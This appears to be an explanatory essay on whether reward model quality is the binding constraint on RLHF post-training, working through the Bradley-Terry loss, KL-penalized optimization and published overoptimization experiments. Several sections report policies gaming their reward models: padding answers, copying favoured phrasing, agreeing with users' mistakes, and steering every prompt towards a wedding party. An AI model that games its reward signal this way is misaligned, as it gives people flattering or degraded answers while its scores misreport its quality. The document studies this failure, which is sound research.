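# Is Reward Model Quality the Binding Constraint on Post-Training?

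## Reward models and the claim that they limit post-training

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word across a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further. Everything they do after pretraining is called post-training. Some of it gives the model good answers to imitate. In other post-training, the model writes responses, a grader scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

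People cannot grade millions of responses one at a time, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second language model, the reward model, to imitate human judgement and grade responses instead. Some researchers and practitioners hold that the reward model's quality limits how good the finished model can be more than the choice or tuning of the training algorithm does. During this stage, the reward model's score is the algorithm's only information about what people want, so the algorithm has no independent way to correct a wrong score. It is hard to say whether this makes the reward model the bottleneck in practice, partly because people who make the claim mean different things by it.

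### From demonstrations to a trained policy

To train InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI first collected demonstrations of good behaviour from hired labelers and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. This supervised step gives the starting policy, $\pi_0$. A policy is the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

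Next, developers sample two responses to the same prompt and ask a judge (a person or another AI model) which is better. The prompt, the two responses and the judge's choice make up one preference pair. Developers ask for comparisons because comparing is easier than writing. Many people who could not write a decent proof or poem can pick the better of two.

The reward model learns from these pairs through the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical tool for ranking competitors from the results of their matches. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, derives it this way. Give every item $i$ a hidden strength $p_i > 0$ and suppose that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Then write each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, so that the score $r_i$ can be any number, positive or negative. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ turns the probability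 into a function of one number, $d$:

$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad d = r_i - r_j$$

The predicted preference depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the gap is 0, the judge should pick each item half the time. If it is 1, the judge should pick the higher-scoring item 73% of the time, and if it is 2, 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these predictions, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself, and raw scores from two separately trained reward models can't be compared directly.

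To turn a language model into a scorer, developers attach a small linear layer that converts the model's final internal state into one number, $r_\theta(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. They then adjust the parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. For a pair with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, that means minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

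A pair contributes a loss of about 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. The larger loss produces a larger parameter update. Lambert notes that practitioners usually make a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

With the reward model fixed, developers train the policy $\pi$ to maximize

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

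The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures in nats how far the trained policy has moved from the starting one. The divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over responses sampled from the trained policy. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty per nat.

The penalty exists because a policy optimized only for the score can produce absurd outputs. The *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, a forum post from early 2023, repeats a story the researcher Paul Christiano used to tell about an OpenAI model that was rewarded for positive sentiment and, after too much training, steered every prompt towards a wedding party. The post also notes that choosing the size of the penalty "feels arbitrary".

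The objective has an exact solution, and the solution makes the role of $\beta$ visible:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the starting policy would write two responses equally often and one scores 2 points higher, the higher-scoring one becomes about 7 times as likely as the other with $\beta = 1$, and about 55 times as likely with $\beta = 0.5$. These ratios are the same even if the 2-point difference is a reward model error.

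Practical methods only approximate this solution, and they do so in different ways. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples responses, uses an additional network to predict the score the policy can expect, and raises the probability of responses that beat the prediction. A clipping rule limits how much any one update can gain from changing a probability by a large amount. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not use the additional network. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and compares each score with the group's average. Best-of-n leaves the policy's parameters unchanged. It draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, so n controls roughly what $\beta$ controls in the other two methods. In this debate, "optimizer" means the method together with settings such as $\beta$ and n.

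Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model by rearranging the formula for $\pi^*$ to express the reward of a response as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so developers can put the expression straight into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the policy on the preference pairs. For DPO, the claim that reward models are the bottleneck is therefore a claim about preference data.

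### What reward model accuracy measures

Most people who speak of a better reward model mean one with higher accuracy. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, define accuracy as the share of preference pairs in which the chosen response gets a higher score than the rejected one:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[r_\theta(x_i,y_{c,i}) > r_\theta(x_i,y_{r,i})\big]$$

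A reward model that guesses at random picks the preferred response in 50% of pairs. Measuring its accuracy on new cases requires pairs that were not in its training data. A reward model benchmark is a fixed set of such pairs, usually sorted into categories like chat and safety, with labels that its builders trust. RewardBench, which Lambert and others released in 2024, is one such benchmark and ranks open reward models on a leaderboard.

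Liu and colleagues built their own test bed from HH-RLHF, a public set of preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. Several reward models that alignment researchers had been using without checking them performed poorly. The best, Starling-34B, reached 80% accuracy on a mixed test set. GPT-J scored 45% on harmlessness and Beaver-7B scored 25% on helpfulness, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

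The same Beaver-7B model scores 87% in the chat category of RewardBench, so a reward model's accuracy depends on the test set and can be excellent on one set of conversations and worse than chance on another. It also depends on the labels. Liu and colleagues discarded the original human verdicts, asked GPT-4 to judge each pair four times, and kept only pairs on which at least three judgements agreed. High accuracy on their test set therefore means agreement with GPT-4 on pairs it judged consistently. GPT-4's verdicts may approximate human preference well (the original labels were noisy), but they don't measure it directly, and the test set leaves out the close calls.

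Accuracy counts only whether a reward model scores the preferred response higher, so it ignores the size of the model's errors. Two reward models can both get 80% of pairs right while one makes small errors and the other occasionally overrates a terrible response by 5 points. With $\beta = 1$, those 5 points multiply the response's relative probability by about 150. The test pairs also may not resemble what a policy writes halfway through training.

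In *Why reward models are key for alignment*, an early 2024 Interconnects essay, Lambert showed how strange reward model scores can be. He fed a public reward model a sentence one word at a time. "I love to walk" scored −0.4 and "I love to walk the dog" scored 2.3. Adding a comma and the word "what" lowered the score to −0.2. The fragment "I love to walk the dog, what do you" then scored 2.4, higher than the completed question, which scored 1.3. He grants that companies like Anthropic and Google have much better reward models. Still, practitioners who train with PPO commonly mark down truncated responses by hand because the scores on those responses vary so wildly.

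### Three versions of the claim

A constraint is binding if loosening it, with everything else held fixed, improves the result. A bakery with idle ovens and too little flour can bake more if it gets more flour, but not if it gets another oven. Let $Q(R,O)$ be the quality of the final policy, as careful human judges would rate it, when developers start from a given $\pi_0$ and train with reward model $R$ and optimizer $O$. People who call the reward model the binding constraint may mean any of three things about $Q$.

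In the ceiling version of the claim, each reward model sets a level of quality that no optimizer can exceed if it has only the starting policy and the score to go by. Researchers could test this by holding the reward model fixed, varying the optimization method and its strength, and having a more trusted judge grade the results. Experiments on overoptimization, where the score keeps climbing after real quality has begun to fall, have this form. The ceiling version gains support if quality peaks at about the same height whichever optimizer researchers use, and the peak rises with a better reward model. It loses support if two optimizers reach clearly different peaks on the same reward model. Even if a ceiling exists, it isn't the binding constraint when current optimizers stop well short of it, and a team then gains more by improving the optimizers.

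The marginal version of the claim is that a unit of effort spent on $R$ raises $Q$ by more than the same unit spent on $O$. Showing that better reward models help does not establish this, since better optimizers may help more. The right experiment tests every combination of several reward models and several optimizers, starts every run from the same policy, and records the effort each improvement took. That effort is hard to compare, because improving a reward model mostly takes annotation money, while improving an optimizer mostly takes researchers' time and computing. Without the effort data, the experiment would still show which of the two affects quality more over the range tested, and that is probably the best one can hope for from published work.

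The investment version is the practical one: laboratories should spend on reward models. It rests on several premises at once.

1. Spending improves reward models.
2. The improvement reaches the trained policy.
3. It survives optimization, which pushes the policy towards responses the reward model has never scored.
4. No other use of the money does better, such as writing automatic checks for tasks with verifiable answers.

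Evidence for the claim would include curves showing how reward model accuracy changes with spending or data, and matched training runs that test whether the extra accuracy improves human ratings. In the chapter on preference data in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that getting the most out of human data costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions, over repeated rounds of training.

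One version of the claim can be true while another is false. If reward models set a ceiling that nobody is near, the ceiling version is true and the marginal version is false. If a better reward model would help greatly but nobody knows how to build one, the marginal version is true, but the investment version fails at its first premise.

### Who makes which claim

Among laboratories, Meta gave the clearest early statement. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe reward model accuracy as one of the most important proxies for the final performance of Llama 2-Chat, Meta's dialogue model, and reason that, "everything else being equal", a better reward model translates directly into a better chat model. That condition includes the match between the responses the reward model learned from and the responses the policy now writes, and training disturbs that match. Meta's researchers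 therefore kept collecting new preference data as the policy improved, and they call this crucial for keeping the reward models "within distribution". They do not compare the reward model with the optimizer, so their statement supports at most part of the marginal version. They measured how accuracy grows with data and model size, but their claim that greater accuracy produces a better chat model is a judgement from practice.

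Liu and colleagues come closer to making this comparison. They complain that alignment researchers concentrate on algorithms and pick reward models by habit, and they ask for work on a "more reliable human proxy" as well as on algorithms. They say a better reward model improves results "at no additional cost, saving efforts in improving alignment algorithms", and they base this claim on published measurements from PPO runs with four reward models of about 7 billion parameters each. On the mixed test set, the reward models had accuracies of 46%, 70%, 72% and 78%, and the resulting policies had final scores of −8.5, −8.2, −7.7 and −7.5 respectively. On the helpfulness set, higher accuracy again went with a higher score, except at the top, where a reward model with 71% accuracy produced a better-scoring policy than one with 80%.

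The final scores are reward model scores, with no human ratings behind them. A comparison that holds PPO fixed can show that the reward model matters, but not that it matters more than the optimizer. "No additional cost" is true only for a team that can download a better reward model somebody else has paid for, so the claim helps a team choose among existing reward models rather than decide whether to invest in a new one.

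In his essay, Lambert mainly complains that researchers neglect reward models. He argues that the environment, which provides the rewards, is the most important part of an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and that researchers take it as given. In RLHF the reward model fills that role, yet engineers treat it as a by-product of building the chat model. When he wrote, he could list only about ten working reward models on Hugging Face. He also objects that most reward model papers at the time were about overoptimization. Those papers address how to make a reward function robust, which he distinguishes from making it good. The distinction is useful for testing the claim that reward models limit post-training, because a reward model can rank ordinary responses very well and still fail when a policy is optimized against it. Lambert reports no gains in trained policies, so the essay is best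 read as a research agenda.

Some people place the difficulty a step before the reward model, in the human judgements. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* lists among the open problems that most of the practical challenge lies in "getting humans to reward the right thing" and doing so at scale. The sentence comes from an older forum comment by a researcher on WebGPT, the project in which Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to answer long questions using a text-based browser. A critic had suggested that RLHF mostly meant crowd workers glancing at text for a few seconds. The commenter replied that WebGPT's contractors had a 17-page manual, had to pass a trial, and spent ten minutes on an average comparison. The commenter estimated that the extra work of doing it this way rather than the quick way made up about a third of the whole project's effort, or two thirds counting the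 model-written citations that helped the judges.

The critic conceded the point about minutes but maintained that briefly trained contractors spending a few minutes per item will not be able to judge much more capable systems. As evidence for the investment version of the claim, the comment is only one participant's estimate from memory. It shows where one team spent its effort, which is some indication of where the team thought the returns were, but a task can take most of the effort because it is hard and still yield little from additional work. The comment also qualifies the claim about reward models, because a reward model that perfectly fits wrong judgements reproduces their errors. In that case, the money is better spent on the judges.

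*The Reward Model is the Bottleneck*, an April 2026 blog post by a practitioner who builds post-training pipelines for AI agents, is the most recent and bluntest version of the claim. It argues that a policy will find whatever a reward model has overfitted to, and describes policies that padded their answers because longer answers had scored better, copied favoured turns of phrase, and agreed with users' mistakes. The post comes close to arguing for the ceiling version when it says that a KL penalty strong enough to stop the exploitation also stops real improvement, so no optimizer setting solves the problem. The practitioner also doubts the Bradley-Terry model itself. When a judge likes one response for its accuracy and the other for its safety, a single score must still rank one above the other, and many such verdicts average into something that serves neither aim. If that is right, more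 preference pairs of the same kind will not help much, which counts against the simplest form of the investment version.

All of this comes from experience, without published measurements, and some of the advice is imprecise. The practitioner expects GRPO to reduce dependence on reward models, but GRPO removes only the network that predicts scores. It still needs the scores themselves, so the dependence falls when an automatic check, such as running the code, supplies them. The practitioner also recommends tracking accuracy on held-out pairs throughout training. The standard is more than 90% on easy pairs, and less than 60% on hard pairs is the sign that the reward model is no longer useful. The practitioner says this accuracy drops as soon as the policy starts exploiting the reward model. But if the reward model is frozen and the pairs are fixed, accuracy cannot drop, however far the policy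 drifts, because neither the scores nor the labels change. Accuracy can reveal exploitation only if someone keeps labelling new pairs from the current policy, as Meta's team did.

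## Whether the reward model sets the ceiling for any optimizer

Testing the ceiling version requires a judge more trusted than the reward model. Plotting quality against optimization strength with human judges would take a very large number of comparisons, because neighbouring points on the curve differ little. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model as the judge instead, and much of the later work on the question copies their design.

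### A reward model in place of the judges

Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI took the 6-billion-parameter reward model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained for InstructGPT and treated its scores as the truth, calling it the gold reward model. A 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy, already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, generated pairs of responses to varied prompts. The gold model labelled 100,000 of these pairs, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 pairs and kept the other 10,000 for validation. Each proxy stood in for a developer's reward model. The researchers optimized the policy against it, with PPO or best-of-n, and scored the resulting responses with the gold model. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged 0 and scaled the gold scores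 to a variance of 1.

One prompt in the paper illustrates the effect. The policy produced many answers to "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and a 12-million-parameter proxy picked among them. Its pick from 10 answers was "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. Its pick from 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Its pick from 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Gold scores on single prompts fluctuate like this, but the average over many prompts rises as optimization gets stronger, flattens, and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising.

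Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the proxies and the gold model share an architecture and much of their training, so they may share errors. If both overrate the same strange responses, the measured decline is smaller than the one people would see. The experiment also leaves out any gap between what the judges' labels reward and what people want.

### Two curves and their peaks

The researchers measure the strength of optimization by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. For best-of-n they calculate the divergence from the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. (All logarithms here are natural.) Two formulas then describe the average gold score $R$:

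$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each method. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient, which is usually written with the same letter.

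The researchers found these formulas by trying several and keeping the ones that fit the data, rather than deriving them from a theory. The reinforcement learning formula must be wrong very close to the start, where it has infinite slope. But the researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, the new results roughly matched its predictions.

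The height of the best-of-n peak follows from school calculus. The slope of $\alpha d - \beta d^2$ is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, which is zero at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Putting that distance back into the formula gives

$$R_{\max} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}\left(\alpha - \frac{\alpha}{2}\right) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

The score peaks at a distance of $\alpha/2\beta$, which a caption in the paper mistakenly gives as the maximum score. At twice this distance, the score returns to its starting value.

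Since $\beta$ is in the denominator, a reward model with a smaller $\beta$ has a higher peak, but the peak also lies further out. The coefficients in this table are made up to keep the arithmetic easy, with $\alpha = 1$ throughout.

| $\beta$ (invented) | Height of peak | KL at peak | n needed to reach it | Gold score at n ≈ 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 4 nats | about 150 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 1.25 | 6.25 nats | about 1,400 | 1.20 |
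| 0.125 | 2.00 | 16 nats | about 24 million | 1.50 |

Halving $\beta$ doubles the ceiling. A developer limited to 150 samples per prompt gets only half of that improvement, and raising the ceiling further will not provide the other half. The optimizer is now the constraint for that developer, even though the curve still has a ceiling. The better reward model still helped, because a smaller $\beta$ raises the whole curve, not only its top.

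For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$ and has height $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With $\alpha = 1$, again an invented value, reducing $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak from 1.36 to 1.79, a gain of 32%. The same proportional cut in $\beta$ raises the best-of-n peak by 25%.

### What raises the peak

With the training data held at 90,000 pairs, Gao and colleagues found that $\beta$ falls smoothly as the proxy grows, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count, for both optimization methods. $\alpha$ also changes smoothly with proxy size in best-of-n, but a single value fits every proxy size in reinforcement learning. A larger proxy therefore helps in reinforcement learning by letting the policy move further before the proxy's errors outweigh the gains. The researchers attribute most of the decline in true reward to proxies failing on responses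 unlike their training data, and interpret the smaller $\beta$ as greater robustness to such responses.

This supports half of the ceiling version, since the peak rises with a better reward model. But the researchers improved the proxies mainly by making them bigger, which any laboratory can do if it has a bigger pretrained model. The finding doesn't automatically transfer to improvements in labels or instructions.

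Training a 12-million-parameter proxy on more comparisons raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization, but the coefficients did not follow a clean curve. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size learned almost nothing. A reward model that guesses at random has a validation loss of $\log 2$, or 0.693. Averaged over proxy sizes, training on 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.686, and training on the same 2,000 four times lowered it to 0.684. A single pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655 and gave much better gold scores. Past the threshold, all the proxies improved with data, and larger ones generally improved faster, but larger proxies did not pass the threshold any sooner. The researchers note that this last result contradicts other findings inside OpenAI and may be a quirk of their setup.

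They also hypothesized that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of how each model reached that loss. If so, a developer could estimate the ceiling from a validation test that takes little compute, and choose between more parameters and more data based on price. The researchers claim only weak evidence for this hypothesis.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) independently replicated the experiment with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold model trained on human preferences, proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Their results were broadly the same, including the benefits of larger proxies and more data. But when they trained five 44-million-parameter proxies on the same data with different random seeds, the proxy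 with the worst validation loss didn't overoptimize, while others with better losses did. The losses differed only slightly, so this doesn't refute the guess for larger gaps in quality, but it suggests that validation loss is a poor guide for choosing between similar reward models.

The replication also found that best-of-n overoptimization was hard to see when the labels were perfectly consistent. Coste and colleagues sampled up to 12,500 responses, or 8.4 nats, and saw a clear decline only after they flipped 25% of the training labels, which is about how often human annotators disagree. A developer who takes the best of a few dozen responses may therefore never come near the peak.

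All these peaks belong to a frozen reward model, and developers can replace theirs partway through. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if a developer divides the distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and trains a new proxy on fresh data before each. Suppose that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and that the distances add up. Then each round gains $\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)$, and the total is

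$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

On this curve the peak is $k$ times as high as with a single proxy. The peak cannot keep rising this way for long, and the researchers expect the formula to break down when the rounds get short. They did not test it experimentally. The formula is still a reason to treat the ceiling as a property of one reward model on one run, which a laboratory can raise by continuing to collect preferences.

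### Whether a different optimizer reaches a higher peak

Gao and colleagues compared PPO with best-of-n on the same proxy reward models and found that PPO needed far more KL divergence for a given effect. Best-of-n picks among responses sampled from the starting policy, so its divergence grows roughly with $\log n$. Each PPO step changes the policy produced by the previous step, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that change has no effect on reward. They conclude that KL divergence is a fair measure of the amount of optimization within one method but a poor one for comparing methods.

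When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. PPO at first gained less gold score than best-of-n for each point of proxy score, but it peaked at a higher gold score. So the experiment that people cite for the strict claim, that a reward model sets one peak gold score for every optimizer, contradicts it. The results still support the looser claim that each method has a peak and that a better proxy raises it. This comparison of two methods can't settle how much of a laboratory's improvement could come from switching methods.

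The standard formula for best-of-n divergence, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, also needs correcting, which widens the gap in efficiency. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other, best-of-n almost always returns the better one once n is large. The true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when each response is so improbable that the n samples almost never repeat, which is easily true of long answers but may not be true of very short ones. The error shifts a best-of-n peak along the horizontal axis but doesn't change its height.

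Settings within one method seem to matter less. When the researchers varied the KL penalty in PPO, with a proxy and a policy of 1.2 billion parameters each, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy settle sooner, at a point that an unpenalized run would have passed through, so it had the same effect as stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score without raising the gold score, so the researchers turned it off in all their other PPO runs.

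If this holds generally, a developer can only move along the curve by tuning the penalty, and raising the curve requires a better reward model. This is probably the paper's best evidence that the reward model sets the ceiling for any optimizer. However, the researchers warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used default PPO settings. PPO's own limit on the size of each update appeared to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and they don't know why.

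With a single proxy and noisy labels, Coste and colleagues had to set the penalty to 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. When they trained five proxies on the same pairs and combined their scores, for example by taking the lowest, a penalty of 0.01 was enough and barely lowered the gold score. Under best-of-n, combining the proxies raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, though part of the gain with noisy labels comes from avoiding the decline at high n. Neither the size of each proxy nor the data had changed, so those two factors alone don't determine the ceiling.

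*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a KL penalty as still the most common regularizer in RLHF in 2026. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that limiting KL divergence restricts how much harm a faulty proxy can do but doesn't make the proxy any less faulty.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when such a limit protects true quality. They write the proxy score as true quality plus an error. If the error is independent of quality and light-tailed (huge errors are exponentially rare), and quality is unbounded, then loosening the penalty raises true quality without bound, so there is no ceiling. If the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can assign a tiny probability to a few greatly overrated responses. Giving a total probability of $c/t$ to responses with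 an error above $t$ adds about $c$ to the average score, and the divergence this adds shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. The proxy score can then rise without bound while true quality stays where it began.

The hump that Gao and colleagues measured matches neither case. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two public reward models and found them consistent with light tails, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that would fool the larger model, but the best they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would take 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points. If the proxies in the other experiments are also light-tailed, the hump likely arises because errors depend on quality. For instance, padding may make an answer worse while raising its score. Kwa and colleagues also think that errors are not independent of quality in practice.

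Overoptimization also occurs when models train directly on preference pairs. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven strengths of KL control and had GPT-4 compare the results with reference summaries. For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the divergence grew. With loose control, the best policy often appeared after only a quarter of the data. The formula for reinforcement learning described these win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$, which is the best-of-n formula, did about equally well, so the results are weak evidence for the exact shape of the curve.

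The method also mattered here. IPO trains each pair towards a fixed gap in scores, while DPO always rewards a wider gap. On the same preference pairs, IPO overoptimized less than DPO, and with the largest model it showed little or no decline. Model size mattered more than method. The 1-billion-parameter model began to decline almost at once, and the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models clearly beat it.

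In experiments with reward models, Gao and colleagues found a weaker effect of policy size. A 6-billion-parameter policy started higher than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Exploitation in that setup depended on the reward model and hardly at all on the policy's capability. However, the study tested only two policy sizes, both tiny by current standards.

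### How much a given number of preference pairs can support

A reward model trained on unlimited data might set no ceiling. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) proves, in a simplified setting, that the fitted reward approaches the true one as data grows, and that overoptimization appears when data is finite. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies how much a policy can improve with a finite number of comparisons. It is the most direct attempt so far to relate a lab's preference data and its optimizer in one formula.

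Their model is deliberately simple. There is a large universe of possible responses, and each has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability $p$. The starting policy chooses among relevant responses without knowing their rewards, so it earns $\mu$ on average. A developer then collects $M$ comparisons, on pairs chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of the prompts to come, and may train any policy whose divergence from the starting one is at most $K$ nats. Call the average improvement over $\mu$ the gain, $\Delta$. Whatever the developer does with the data,

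$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The formula contains one limit from the optimizer and one from the data, and the lower of them applies. The proof treats them separately.

For the optimizer's limit, compare the new policy with the starting one, under which the chosen response has an ordinary, normally distributed reward. A standard inequality from information theory states that moving to a distribution at divergence $K$ can raise the average of any quantity $f$ to at most $K$ plus the logarithm of the old average of $e^f$. Take $f$ to be $t$ times the chosen response's reward above $\mu$, for some positive number $t$. For a normal distribution that logarithm is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$, so after dividing by $t$,

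$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This is true for every $t$, so the developer's gain is at most the minimum of the right-hand side, which is $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$. This half does not depend on preference data and holds even for a developer who knows every reward exactly.

The data's limit begins with counting. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses. The labels carry no information about any other response, so choosing one of those earns $\mu$ on average. Of the responses in the data, about $2pM$ at most are relevant to a given prompt. The developer can therefore do no better than to pick the best of them every time, or to gain nothing if they are all below average. Call the gain of this perfect picker $Z$. The average of $e^{tZ}$ is at most the sum of the averages for each candidate, which gives $(1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. Taking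 logarithms and dividing by $t$,

$$\Delta \le \frac{\log(1+2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

and the best choice of $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$. The logarithm comes from a familiar fact about normal distributions. The best of a hundred draws is only a little better than the best of ten, because very good draws are so rare.

For example, suppose $\sigma = 1$ and one response in a thousand is relevant to a prompt, so $p = 0.001$. The table gives the largest possible gain.

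| Comparisons $M$ | $K = 2$ | $K = 5$ | $K = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 2.47 | 2.47 |
| 100,000 | 2.00 | 3.16 | 3.26 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 3.16 | 3.90 |
| 10,000,000 | 2.00 | 3.16 | 4.45 |

With a budget of 10 nats, going from 10,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 raises the bound from 2.47 to 3.90, and data remains the limit up to about 11 million comparisons. With a budget of 2 nats, the bound is 2 in every row, so the extra 990,000 comparisons don't raise it. Best-of-16 has a budget of about 1.8 nats, so under these assumptions a developer using it stops benefiting from more data after roughly 2,600 comparisons.

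By contrast, many of the PPO runs in the replication by Coste and colleagues go well past 15 nats of divergence, while $\log(1+2pM)$ is only 14.5 even for a million comparisons that are all relevant to every prompt. Taken at face value, this puts PPO deep in the region where data is the limit. But the comparison is loose, because much of PPO's divergence comes from changes that don't affect reward, and Coste and colleagues estimate divergence differently for PPO.

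The theorem supports the ceiling claim only conditionally. Data sets the limit when the optimizer has plenty of room, and the optimizer sets it when data is plentiful. But four features of the theoretical model restrict what it can establish about real reward models.

- It has no overoptimization in it. The proxy in the theorem is the best possible estimate given the data, and optimizing such a proxy harder never lowers the expected gain. Once data is the limit, extra divergence is wasted but does no harm. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured comes from proxies that are worse than this.
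- The bound may be far above what anyone can achieve. Aouad and colleagues show that a gain of similar size is attainable, by comparing every pair within a chosen set of about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, but only if $p\sqrt{2M}$ is at least 4. With $p = 0.001$ that takes 8 million comparisons.
- Rewards are independent, so a comparison between two responses reveals nothing about a third. A real reward model is useful because it generalizes. If it learns from some pairs that correct answers beat wrong ones, it can apply that to responses no one has compared. The data's limit could then be too pessimistic, perhaps by a lot. The number $p$ stands in for generalization between prompts, and there is no obvious way to measure it.
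- The reward model's size does not appear anywhere, although it mattered a great deal in the earlier experiments.

Given these simplifications, the formula matches the paper's own experiment surprisingly well. The gold model was a public reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The researchers had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write 600 responses to each of 1,000 real user prompts, then paired the responses within each prompt, for 300,000 pairs in all. In each setting they trained ten proxies, on between 600 and 300,000 pairs. Then they sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n at many values of n, and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy reached. They also ran a test that replaced best-of-n with exponential reweighting, which applies the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective,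 $\pi^*$, to the sampled responses.

If data is the limit, the peak should grow in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$. The researchers fitted that curve and three alternatives, each with two free parameters. The table gives the share of variation each explains ($R^2$) in four of their ten settings. In the noisy-label settings, about a third of the labels differ from the gold model's preference.

| Setting | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
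|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B proxy, exact labels, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B proxy, noisy labels, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B proxy, noisy labels, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B proxy, exact labels, reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

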